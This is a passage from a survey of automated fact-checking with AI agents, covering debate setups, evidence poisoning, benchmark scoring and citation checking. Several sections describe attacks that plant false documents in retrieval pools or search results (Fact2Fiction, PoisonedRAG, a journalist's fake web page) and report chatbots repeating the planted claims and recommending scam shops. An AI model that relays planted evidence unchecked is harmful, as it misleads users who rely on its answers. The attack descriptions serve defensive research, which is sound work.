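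The simplest remedy is a hidden vote, in which the program records each agent's verdict before any agent sees another's. This prevents conformity, but it can't help agents that have already read the same false page. The closest evidence is the experiment by Choi and colleagues, which didn't involve fact-checking. In it, the vote before debate beat the best debate by about three points on average. A pipeline can still hold a debate and show the first vote beside the final one.

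In CARP, opposing teams added 1.5 to 3.2 points, which gives some support for assigning one agent to dissent. The risk is false balance, because an agent told to disagree will also raise objections to true claims, and DebateCV's untrained moderator often mistook such objections for real conflict. CARP reduces this risk by telling agents to admit when they can't find evidence for their side. A dissenter would probably help more if it had its own search tool and a specific task, such as finding out who published the story first.

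## What happens when someone plants false evidence

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, posted an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that does not exist. He wanted to see whether chatbots would repeat the claim.

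They did so within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini repeated the text almost word for word, in the Gemini app and in the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results. ChatGPT also repeated the story. Anthropic's Claude did not, though it may only have been slower to find the page.

### Claims with no other evidence

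Almost nobody had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, and no other page covered the topic. A chatbot that looked for a second source would have found none, as with bixonimania in 2024. It should have abstained, or at least said that the story came from one man's website. Comparing several sources helps only if good counter-evidence exists. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do computer-security work, finds that false documents often succeed because nothing contradicts them.

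A planted story may fail if it has even a little competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that ranked her first, but the AI answer still named Germain as the hot dog eating champion. He suggests in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his version appeared on more pages by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was untrue.

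Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo tried the question later, Google's AI Overview replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the story to "a single misleading or humorous source". But the BBC's account of the trick was online by then, so the answers may have improved because of this new evidence, not because the models had become better at assessing sources. Germain had also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer at Scientific American searched for them, the AI Overview described two of the fictional officers as real.

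Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, as eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports. Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced.

Companies use the same weakness to sell things. Germain gives the example of a brand of cannabis gummies that AI answers described as "free from side effects". *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots shopping questions about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as shops impersonating a real retailer, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Small brands were the most affected, probably because they have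 fewer genuine pages.

### False documents among genuine ones

Most claims that reach a fact-checker have some genuine coverage, so a planted document has to compete with it. In *FACT2FICTION*, presented at AAAI 2026, He and colleagues measured how well false documents do this. They started with 500 AVeriTeC claims and, for each system, kept only those it had correctly supported or refuted. This left 269 claims for DEFAME, 274 for InFact and 265 for a simple checker that searches once with the whole claim.

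Each claim came with a fixed evidence pool of about 823 genuine documents on average. He and colleagues added false documents that argued for the opposite verdict, in numbers equal to between 1% and 8% of the genuine ones, or roughly 8 to 66 documents. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, ran both the attack and the checkers. The main measures were:

- Attack success rate = claims whose verdict was reversed ÷ claims attacked
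- System fail rate = claims with any wrong verdict ÷ claims attacked

If a false claim's verdict changes from refuted to supported, the claim counts towards both rates. If the checker abstains instead, the claim counts only towards the second. The table gives attack success rates for Fact2Fiction, which He and colleagues designed for agent systems, and for PoisonedRAG, an older attack designed for simpler systems.

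| Checker | PoisonedRAG, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4% | 57.4% | 43.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 59.9% |

Splitting the claim gave some protection against the older attack, PoisonedRAG. At the 8% level, the attack reversed 57.4% of the simple checker's verdicts but only 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's. Splitting can help with the Connery claim, for example, because a false document saying that Connery wrote the letter doesn't answer a question about what kind of website first published the story. The genuine documents about Scoopertino can still settle that part.

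The newer attack removed most of this advantage. With false documents equal to 1% of the pool, Fact2Fiction reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's, about the same as for the simple checker. The system fail rates were higher, at 55.8% for DEFAME and 65.3% for InFact, because the systems abstained or reported conflicting evidence on many other claims.

When false documents made up 1% of the pool, they accounted for 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved and 25.4% of what InFact retrieved. InFact's verdicts were still reversed slightly more often than DEFAME's, so keeping most of the false documents away from the judge isn't enough to protect the verdict.

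Some of these failures might have happened even without an attack. In the Fact2Fiction experiments, the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, where answers vary from run to run, and were tested on claims that each checker had got right once. The main comparison didn't include a second run without planted evidence, which would have shown how many verdicts change by chance. The crudest attack, which only restated the false claim or called the true one false, reversed 17.8% of DEFAME's verdicts and 14.6% of InFact's at the 1% level. Chance probably accounts for no more reversals than this attack produced, which still leaves a large effect for Fact2Fiction.

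### Justifications help attackers too

Fact2Fiction assumes that an attacker can submit a claim to the checker before planting evidence and read the justification for its verdict. Readers can use that justification to judge the evidence for themselves, but an attacker can also use it to work out what the false evidence should contradict.

He et al. measured how much the justifications helped the attack by removing one use of them at a time. At the 1% level, each removal lowered the attack success rate by 1.5 to 7.8 points on DEFAME and by 2.6 to 12.4 points on InFact. At the 8% level, the drop was 3.0 to 6.6 points across the two systems. They didn't report results for an otherwise identical attack that made no use of justifications.

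Hiding justifications would therefore make attacks somewhat less effective, but it would have a serious drawback. A reader who receives a false verdict couldn't see that it relies on an unknown website. An attacker could also run a pipeline whose code is public, such as RealTiCheck, and read the justifications privately. Fact-checkers are probably right to keep publishing their reasons and to look for other defenses.

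### One false page at the top of the search

The results come from a fixed pool of documents and a small, older model. He and colleagues report similar findings with Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but those models are also old. More importantly, they put the false documents straight into the pool. On the live web, a planted page must get into a search engine's index and then rank high enough for an agent to open it.

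In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested search ranking with somewhat newer models. They generated four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so no model could know the answers in advance. Agents searched these worlds to answer 587 questions, ten times each. In half the runs, the first search returned one extra article at the top, which made detailed but false claims. Several independent articles supported the true answer, and the agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

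When false evidence was planted, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The other five models (o3, o1, GPT-4o, o4-mini and o1-mini) also did much worse. The agents rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. They could have found the true articles, so a lack of other sources, as in the hot-dog case, doesn't explain this result.

Outside the test, an agent may already know something about the subject or recognise the names of reliable publishers, advantages that Shah and Ozgur deliberately removed. Their questions also asked for short answers rather than verdicts on claims, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. The test measured the effect of a false page already ranked first, but not how hard it is to get one there. That depends partly on the search program. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) found 19% exposure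 to hostile content with BM25, while programs that rank pages with a language model resisted it better but needed far more computing.

### Filters for planted documents

A pipeline could try to remove false documents before the judge reads them. He and colleagues tested three such defences at the 1% level:

- *Rewording the claim* before checking it lowered Fact2Fiction's success rate to 39.4% on both systems.
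- *Filtering clustered documents* lowered it to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact. This method divides the retrieved documents into two groups by meaning and drops a group whose members are suspiciously alike.
- *Looking for unnatural text* was no use, because the false documents read as naturally as the genuine ones.

The clustering filter is worth having, but about 47% of the verdicts were still wrong with it. It worked better on the older attack, whose success rate fell to 10.0% on DEFAME and 13.9% on InFact. The filter could also discard genuine evidence that is nearly identical, such as the same agency report printed in forty newspapers.

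A newer filter called GLAD is based on nearly the opposite assumption, that genuine passages about a claim resemble one another and false ones fit in less well (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*). GLAD scores each of 20 retrieved passages on how much its meaning and vocabulary differ from the rest, then keeps the ten least suspicious. It detected 70 to 86% of the false passages. An earlier filter, RAGDefender, detected 27 to 38%, although its developers had reported 94% against the attacks they tested.

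Detecting false passages is useful only if the verdicts improve. Qazi and colleagues measure this as a recovery rate:

recovery = (F1 with the filter − F1 under attack) ÷ (F1 without an attack − F1 under attack)

In the worst case, a dataset of political claims with six possible verdicts, false passages lowered F1 from 0.28 to 0.15. GLAD recovered 73 to 80% of the loss on that dataset. A 75% recovery would bring F1 back to about 0.25. When there was no attack, GLAD barely reduced performance.

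These figures don't carry over directly to a chain of agents. The verdicts came from a small trained classifier, and Qazi and colleagues contaminated only its training evidence, then tested it on clean evidence. GLAD also works only if most passages are genuine. In the Fact2Fiction experiment, nearly two-thirds of what DEFAME retrieved was false even at the 1% level, so a filter that removed outliers might have removed the genuine passages. It could also remove the one page that identifies a story as satire.

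Asking a critic to look for problems helps only if it knows which problems to look for. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), models examined data from a tampered knowledge graph. When a prompt named the exact kind of tampering, models using tools caught it in 96.7 to 100% of cases. When the prompt only asked about possible concerns, all three models objected to sound data exactly as often as to false data. A dissenting agent in a fact-checking pipeline could have the same difficulty.

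Research on defences has lagged behind research on attacks. Qazi and colleagues cite a survey that lists 53 attacks on automated fact-checking and finds a matching defence for fewer than a quarter of them.

### Fact-checking as a defence for other agents

Planted evidence is a problem for any agent that reads the web, including one that books flights or chooses a charity. Much of the security research on such agents concerns hidden instructions, such as a line in a web page telling the agent to send money to a stranger. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that an attacker doesn't need instructions. A page could offer airline tickets for £100 and falsely promise to refund 90% after three days. An agent looking for cheap tickets would have a good reason to buy them, and a program that searches for hidden commands wouldn't flag the page.

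Schlichtkrull concludes that agents need to choose which claims are worth checking, look for other evidence, investigate the source, decide whom to believe and explain the decision to the user, as fact-checkers do. An agent can't protect itself by refusing to be persuaded, because it searches in order to learn from what it reads. It also can't reliably recognise a lie from the way it is written.

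His experiment tested part of this idea with 19 models. Each model acted as a research agent that had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. There were 60 cases, ten each on charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products. The table shows how often each of four models included the document, and the average for all 19.

| Model | No help | With a fact-check | With a warning about the source | With both |
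|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of 19 models | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

For all 19 models, a critical description of the source worked better than a sentence refuting the document. This is good evidence for having an agent in the pipeline find out who published a story. Larger models didn't reliably relay fewer of the documents. Without either kind of help, Llama 3.1 8B relayed 78.3% of them, while the 405B version relayed 95.0%.

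Fake charities fooled the models almost every time. Schlichtkrull points out that donations peak straight after a disaster, before much reliable evidence is available. An agent that responds right away is in the same position as the chatbots that found only Germain's page.

The experiment overstates how well the defence would work in use. All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and some of the improvement may come from indiscriminate caution. Schlichtkrull also wrote the fact-checks and warnings himself, whereas a real agent would have to find them. He notes that the best systems of the time gave the right verdict on only 60 to 65% of real claims. If an agent received a correct fact-check 65% of the time and no help otherwise, the average model would pass on about 56% of the documents (0.65 × 39% + 0.35 × 88%). A wrong fact-check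 could be worse than none, and planted evidence could mislead the checker too.

### Networks of false news sites

Governments and their supporters plant false evidence on a much larger scale than one reporter with a website. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes a NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard, which had already found more than 150 sites posing as local news outlets, asked the chatbots about 19 false stories linked to a Russian network. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of nearly 600 responses. A different pro-Russian network, Pravda, published more than 10,000 articles a day in 2025, according to The Daily Declaration (2025).

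*Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, published by beSpacific, reports that the share of chatbot answers containing false claims rose from 18% to 35% in the year to NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. Over the same period, the chatbots gained access to live web pages, and their refusal rate fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining answers were debunkings, the share of debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65%.

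A chatbot that repeats a story from a network of fake news sites may have found it elsewhere, because the same story may be widespread on social media. A citation to one of the network's sites is better evidence of where the chatbot got the story. When NewsGuard asked Microsoft's Copilot how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach their president, the chatbot cited an AmigoNews.net article with a false figure of eight million. French authorities had identified the site as part of a network of 13 fake news sites.

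NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. For the article, NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July 2026, based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. Half of the questions assumed the false story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

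The chatbots also let false stories go unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them. These results suggest that such networks have no special influence over chatbots, whatever their makers intended. The networks may still have some effect, since Claude's answers cited state-aligned sources more often when they failed to debunk a story than when they succeeded.

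The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links. This is partly fair, since half the questions were deliberately misleading. But context can come too late in an answer. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't say until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

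A high failure rate can also come from a chatbot refusing to answer. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from the Chinese chatbots declining to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive.

NPR also spoke to Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich. In a working paper, he reports that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers have also found that models may do much better on these questions once their training data includes fact-checking articles.

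## What benchmark scores measure and what they miss

To score a fact-checking pipeline, researchers run it on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of claims with official verdicts, and count how often its verdicts match the official ones. Most published scores come from benchmarks made from old fact-checks. If a model handles a false story better once its training data includes a fact-check of it, these scores will overstate how well the model handles a new rumour.

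### Right verdicts and right evidence

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the official ones, depends heavily on the mix of claims. In the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, 71.9% of the 1,000 test claims had the verdict "refuted", so a program that always gave that verdict would be 71.9% accurate. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on the four verdicts, would be 0.21. It would have an F1 of 0.84 on refuted claims, from a precision of 0.719 and a recall of 1, and an F1 of zero on the other three verdicts.

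Neither measure shows whether a pipeline found any evidence. FEVER's organisers therefore gave credit for a verdict only if the pipeline also returned the right evidence. This was easy to check, because FEVER's evidence consists of sentences from Wikipedia, and a program can look for the listed ones. On the open web, the same fact appears on many pages in different words. For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues replaced the exact match with an approximate one:

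AVeriTeC score = claims with the right verdict and good enough evidence ÷ all claims

The evidence is good enough if its similarity to the annotators' reference evidence passes a cutoff. Only the first ten question-answer pairs count. There is no penalty for extra material, since useful background shouldn't lower a score.

### Matching words and matching facts

The original similarity measure was Hungarian METEOR. METEOR counts the words that two texts share, including related forms and synonyms. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best way to match the reference pairs with the submitted ones, using each submitted pair only once, and the evidence score is the average over the reference pairs. The first contest, described by Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, set the cutoff at 0.25. For a single match, the usual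 software calculates:

- P = shared words ÷ submitted words
- R = shared words ÷ reference words
- penalty = 0.5 × (runs ÷ shared words)³
- METEOR = (1 − penalty) × P × R ÷ (0.9 × P + 0.1 × R)

A run is an unbroken stretch of shared words, so the penalty is larger when the shared words are scattered. Here is an invented example for the Connery claim, ignoring punctuation:

| Source | Question and answer | METEOR | Reference facts covered |
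|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Was the letter genuine? No, it was satire from Scoopertino. | | |
| Pipeline A | Who first published Connery's reply? Scoopertino, a site whose stories are all jokes. | 0.05 | 2 of 2 |
| Pipeline B | Was the letter genuine? Yes, it was in Apple's archive. | 0.59 | 0 of 2 |

Pipeline B shares six of its ten words with the reference, in two runs of consecutive words, so precision and recall are both 0.6, the penalty is 0.02 and the score is 0.59. It passes the cutoff although it contradicts the reference. Pipeline A shares only the word "Scoopertino", so it would get no credit even with the right verdict.

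The last column shows how a careful reader would apply the newer measure. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, have a language model split the reference into separate facts and check each one against the submitted evidence:

recall = reference facts that the submitted evidence supports ÷ all reference facts

In the example, the reference contains two facts: the letter was not genuine, and it was satire from Scoopertino. Pipeline A's answer supports both and pipeline B's supports neither, which reverses the result.

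Comparing facts doesn't work when two sets of evidence are both correct but have no facts in common. One example in the Ev2R paper concerns how much South Africans drink compared with people in other countries. A checker could use the country's rank, ninth out of 53 African countries, or its average consumption of 7.1 litres a person. Neither fact implies the other, so if one is the reference, the other has a recall of zero. The full Ev2R measure partly allows for this, because half of it is a trained classifier's confidence in the official verdict given the submitted evidence. The other half is an F1 score from the fact comparison. The contest uses only the recall from that comparison.

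### How a new measure changed the ranking

The 2025 contest had strict limits on computing. Akhtar and colleagues required models that anyone can download, a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory, a fixed evidence pool and an average of no more than a minute per claim. They switched to Ev2R recall with a cutoff of 0.5. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, the winning team's paper, give the old and new scores side by side:

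| System | Judge | Old score | New score | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | Qwen3 14B | 0.41 | 0.33 | 54 |
| HUMANE (HerO 2) | Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 0.27 | 29 |
| Yellow Flash | Phi-4 14B | 0.16 | 0.25 | 32 |
| FZIGOT | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 19 |
| EFC | Phi-4 14B | 0.49 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Checkmate | Phi-4 14B | 0.38 | 0.20 | 23 |
| Organisers' baseline | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 34 |

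A seventh team, OldJoe, scored 0.15 on the new measure. On the old measure, the organisers' baseline has the highest score in the table, and the eventual winner is fifth.

METEOR gives recall nine times the weight of precision, so a long passage that contains most of the reference's words can score well even if the rest of it is irrelevant. EFC and the baseline both submitted whole retrieved passages as answers, which may have helped them. But Yellow Flash did the same and had the lowest score on the old measure, so length can't fully explain the scores. Ullrich and Drchal also mention a known exploit of the old measure, submitting the same evidence several times. Each submitted pair can match only one reference pair, so extra copies can match more reference pairs.

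The new measure is better but still rough. The organisers had people rate how much of the reference evidence each of 198 samples covered, and the correlation between those ratings and the score was about 0.41. A year earlier, with METEOR, the correlation had been close to zero. One of the highest-scoring samples was about the starting salaries of British teachers. The pipeline's figures were £21,500 for 2010 and £22,000 for 2018, while the reference had £21,588 and £23,720. The model that compared them seems to have been misled by similar wording, a fault Ev2R was meant to correct.

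Low scores are also hard to interpret. The raters found 79% of the samples mostly or very relevant to the claim, but said that 41% covered little or none of the reference. Some pipelines had probably found good evidence that the annotators hadn't used.

The fixed pool makes the search easier than it would be on the open web, because the organisers built it partly by searching with the annotators' questions and answers. In a check on 20 claims, searching the web with the claim alone found complete evidence for six. Searching with questions written by a model found it for nine, with the annotators' questions for 16, and with the organisers' full set of queries for 19. The organisers then added the annotators' documents to the pool. A pipeline checking a new claim has no such help, so even a score of 0.33 is probably too high an estimate of how well it would do.

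### The 2026 contest

The next contest, in early 2026, used claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on 352 test claims. HUMANE won with 0.545, ahead of ADA-AGGR with 0.537 and AIC CTU with 0.347. The baseline scored 0.114. The winning entry is a chain of several agents, described in *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

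The rise from 0.33 to 0.55 doesn't measure a year's progress, because the two contests used different claims and rules. The later one lowered the evidence cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 and allowed commercial models. Its top three teams used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, all of which now have successors.

The first two teams were three claims apart, and the evidence score isn't accurate enough to separate them. Its correlation with human ratings of coverage was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For HUMANE's evidence, the correlation was 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included images that the human raters often considered unnecessary.

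The systems still did very poorly on rare verdicts. HUMANE scored zero on claims labelled "not enough evidence", and the best result was the baseline's 0.19, or about four of the 21 claims.

### Four datasets, several different winners

A good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, published in August 2026, compares nine models and pipelines on four datasets. Besides AVeriTeC, it uses SciFact (biomedical claims written by experts), ClimateFEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia) and ClimateCheck (social media posts checked against 394,269 scientific abstracts). The table gives accuracy for six of the set-ups. Sanctuary is Yellow Flash's pipeline.

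| System | Reads evidence? | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | No | 55.2% | 42.7% | 60.2% | 39.6% |
| Longformer | No | 57.5% | 46.1% | 61.8% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 64.0% | 47.0% | 53.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with BM25 | Yes | 70.8% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Sanctuary | Yes | 70.9% | 70.2% | 37.0% | 44.6% |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 60.6% | 56.6% | 39.7% | 45.2% |

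The ranking also depends on the measure. On AVeriTeC, Sanctuary is ten points more accurate than AIC CTU, but AIC CTU leads 0.54 to 0.22 on the old AVeriTeC score.

The first two systems in the table see only the text of the claim. They learn from training examples which words tend to go with which verdict, and on ClimateCheck they beat every system that read evidence. Their ability to predict verdicts from wording reveals a weakness in the dataset. The comparison is a little unfair, because these classifiers trained on ClimateCheck's own claims and the two contest pipelines did not. But that advantage can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B, with the same prompt, was 19 points less accurate on ClimateCheck with retrieved evidence than without it. The posts are full of slang and hashtags, and the search often returned irrelevant abstracts.

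Errors in the official labels make all these comparisons less reliable. Two Claude models reviewed 40 apparent errors, and both classed 38% of them as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. The study therefore treats differences of less than about five points as unreliable, which would leave no clear winner among the top four on ClimateFEVER.

### Is retrieval the main bottleneck?

Two Llama 3.1 models scored 14 to 22 points higher when given the annotators' evidence, and the study concludes from this that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

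Those gains still leave many errors. Llama 3.1 70B gained 18 points on SciFact, but if it started near the 47% in the table, it would still have been wrong on about a third of the claims. On ClimateCheck it gained 15 points, and the same calculation puts its score with perfect evidence at about 50%, lower than its score with no evidence.

The stage-by-stage audit by Pavlíček and colleagues also suggests that retrieval is the larger problem for a pipeline that searches a big collection, but the judge would still make errors even if the search were perfect. In AVeriTeC, the annotators' evidence consists of short answers, so some of the gain from "perfect retrieval" comes from the annotators having already read the documents.

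A newer model makes the conclusion harder to assess. The study gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved by matching words | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Replacing the retrieved passages with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy on AVeriTeC by 49 points, which the study attributes to retrieval. But the model was already right on 51 of the 63 claims (81%) without any evidence, and the annotators' evidence raised that to only 55. Most of the 49-point gain therefore came from removing bad passages, which had lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model abstained when they didn't address the claim. The model's high accuracy without evidence is harder to explain.

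### Claims that a model has seen before

One likely answer is *leakage*, meaning that a system had access to the answers before the test. AVeriTeC's original claims date from 2021 or earlier, and fact-checks of them have been online for years. A model trained on those articles may have memorized the verdicts. A correct verdict could also come from knowledge of the underlying facts, which is legitimate, or from a guess based on the claim's wording, and accuracy scores can't distinguish these three cases.

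Newer test sets only postpone the problem of leakage. The claims in the 2025 contest date from 2024, but Akhtar and colleagues estimate that Qwen3, the most widely used model in that contest, was trained on data up to March 2025. In the 2026 contest, only 22 of the 352 test claims appeared after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. HUMANE scored 0.73 on those 22 claims and 0.53 on the older ones. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern, but with so few claims this is weak evidence either way.

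Published fact-checks can also leak into the evidence pool, despite AVeriTeC's rule against pages newer than the claim. When annotators couldn't date a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later. Google also gets some dates wrong. The 2026 contest's organisers removed all fact-checking sites from their pool. This makes the test stricter but less realistic, because a newsroom should not ignore an older fact-check of the same rumour.

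Testing on claims that are only hours old, as in RealTiCheck's field study, avoids most leakage, but experts must check every claim themselves. Continuing to collect new fact-checks after a benchmark is published takes less work.

### VeriTaS, a benchmark with new claims every quarter

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL conference, does this automatically. The benchmark has 25,000 claims, some with images or video, from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages. It covers each quarter from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2026 with 1,000 claims, and the team has promised updates until at least the end of 2028.

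Language models extract the claim from a fact-checking article, rewrite it so that it makes sense on its own, and find the original post. Four models then read the article and score the claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound). The program averages their scores and discards claims on which the models differ too much. On 204 claims that people also scored, the models and the people agreed 97.5% of the time on whether the claim was sound, unsound or uncertain.

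Fact-checkers rarely write about true claims, so models turn about half of the false ones into corrected versions. This balances the benchmark, so a program that called every claim false would be right only about half the time. Rothermel and colleagues found no sign that any recognisable style in the corrected versions helped the models they tested.

The main measure is the squared difference between a system's score and the official one, averaged over all claims. If a claim's official score is −1, an answer of −0.8 gives a squared error of 0.04, abstaining with a 0 gives 1, and a confident false verdict of +1 gives 4.

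Without web search, the average error of the models tested rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before the end of their training data to above 0.8 on later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Error also rose on text-only claims, so the growing share of video doesn't explain the increase. These results are good evidence that older benchmarks overstate how well models can judge new claims from memory.

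Web search closed much of the gap for the better models. The next table gives the average error on claims from the first quarter of 2026. DEFAME is the pipeline that plans its own searches.

| Model | No search | Ordinary search | Inside DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

A system would have an error of 0.18 if it completely reversed one verdict in every 22 claims and got the rest exactly right. All three models did worse inside DEFAME than with a simple search tool. Video accounts for part of the gap, but DEFAME was also worse on text-only claims (0.28 compared with 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.6). Pipelines designed around older models may now make newer models perform worse. Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since this test, so the figures are a little out of date.

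### Which sourcing failures the scores can detect

VeriTaS scores only verdicts, so it can reveal a sourcing failure only when the verdict is wrong, and even then it doesn't show the cause. Accuracy and macro-F1 have the same limit. For example, a pipeline that counts forty copies of one news agency report as forty independent sources still gets full credit whenever the report is right.

The AVeriTeC score takes evidence into account but doesn't reveal circular sourcing. Ev2R recall is the same whether a pipeline submits one article or ten copies of it, because the copies add no new facts. Under the old measure, duplicates could even raise the score.

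Citation laundering is just as hard to detect. Contestants have to give a web address for their evidence, but the score compares only the content, so a sentence gets the same mark whether it comes from a blog or a medical journal. If the annotators relied on a laundered source, a pipeline that traced the statement to its origin and rejected it would lose credit.

The benchmarks are somewhat better at detecting fabricated evidence, because some of their claims began as satire. In the 2025 AVeriTeC test set, fact-checkers had identified a satirical source for 5.6% of the claims, or about 56. A pipeline that took the satire for news would probably return *supported* and lose the point. But pipelines are scored on their final verdict and evidence regardless of whether their agents agreed, so the score can't show whether all the agents accepted the same fake. Akhtar and colleagues break the results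 down by type of claim and by verdict, but not by whether the source was satirical. Publishing each team's score on the satirical claims would be an easy first measure of how often pipelines mistake satire for evidence.

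## Tests that reveal bad sourcing and false agreement

Suppose a checker is right on 90% of ordinary claims but only 20% of claims whose sources copy one another, and these make up a tenth of the test set. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%, or 83%. A second checker that scores 85% and 60% on the same two groups has an overall accuracy of 82.5%, so it ranks just below the first even though it is right three times as often on claims with copied sources.

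A separate score for each group would show the difference if the rare group is large enough. With 100 claims, a score of 20% is accurate to within about 8 points, and with 20 claims, to within about 18 points. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which presents a test set of 1,913 Japanese claims, also concludes that one score from one set-up can't describe how well a model checks facts. The usual benchmarks don't record which claims have copied or laundered sources, so researchers generally have to create these problems deliberately.

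### Checking that a source exists

Of the four questions to ask of any citation, whether the source exists is the easiest to automate. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, describe a program that does this for scientific references with five agents:

1. An extractor reads the reference list in a PDF and separates each entry into title, authors, journal and other details.
2. A memory agent compares the entry with references the program has already verified, and accepts a close match at once.
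3. A web search agent looks for the remaining references and reads the top results.
4. A judge compares the details with what the search found, and accepts the reference if they are consistent.
5. A scholar agent looks up anything still unresolved in sources such as Google Scholar, and the judge rules again.

The extractor runs on Qwen3-VL and the judge on Gemini 3 Flash. On references from real manuscripts, the program caught 444 of 467 fakes, a recall of 95.1%. It also flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine references, which lowered its precision to 74.9% and would mean about two false alarms in a paper with 40 genuine references. The memory step could also let errors through, because a reference with one wrong word in its title may be close enough to a stored reference to pass.

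CiteTracer, which Li, Lin and Ma (2026) present in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, labels references genuine, false or, when it can't settle them, uncertain. It first reads each reference, checking the text against an image of the page. It then searches in order of effort: a store of known references, any link in the reference itself, eight scholarly databases and finally the web. A program compares the details one by one, and unclear cases go to one of three judges, which specialise in genuine, uncertain and false references. When a single general judge replaced these three, F1 on uncertain references fell from 95.8 to 20.8.

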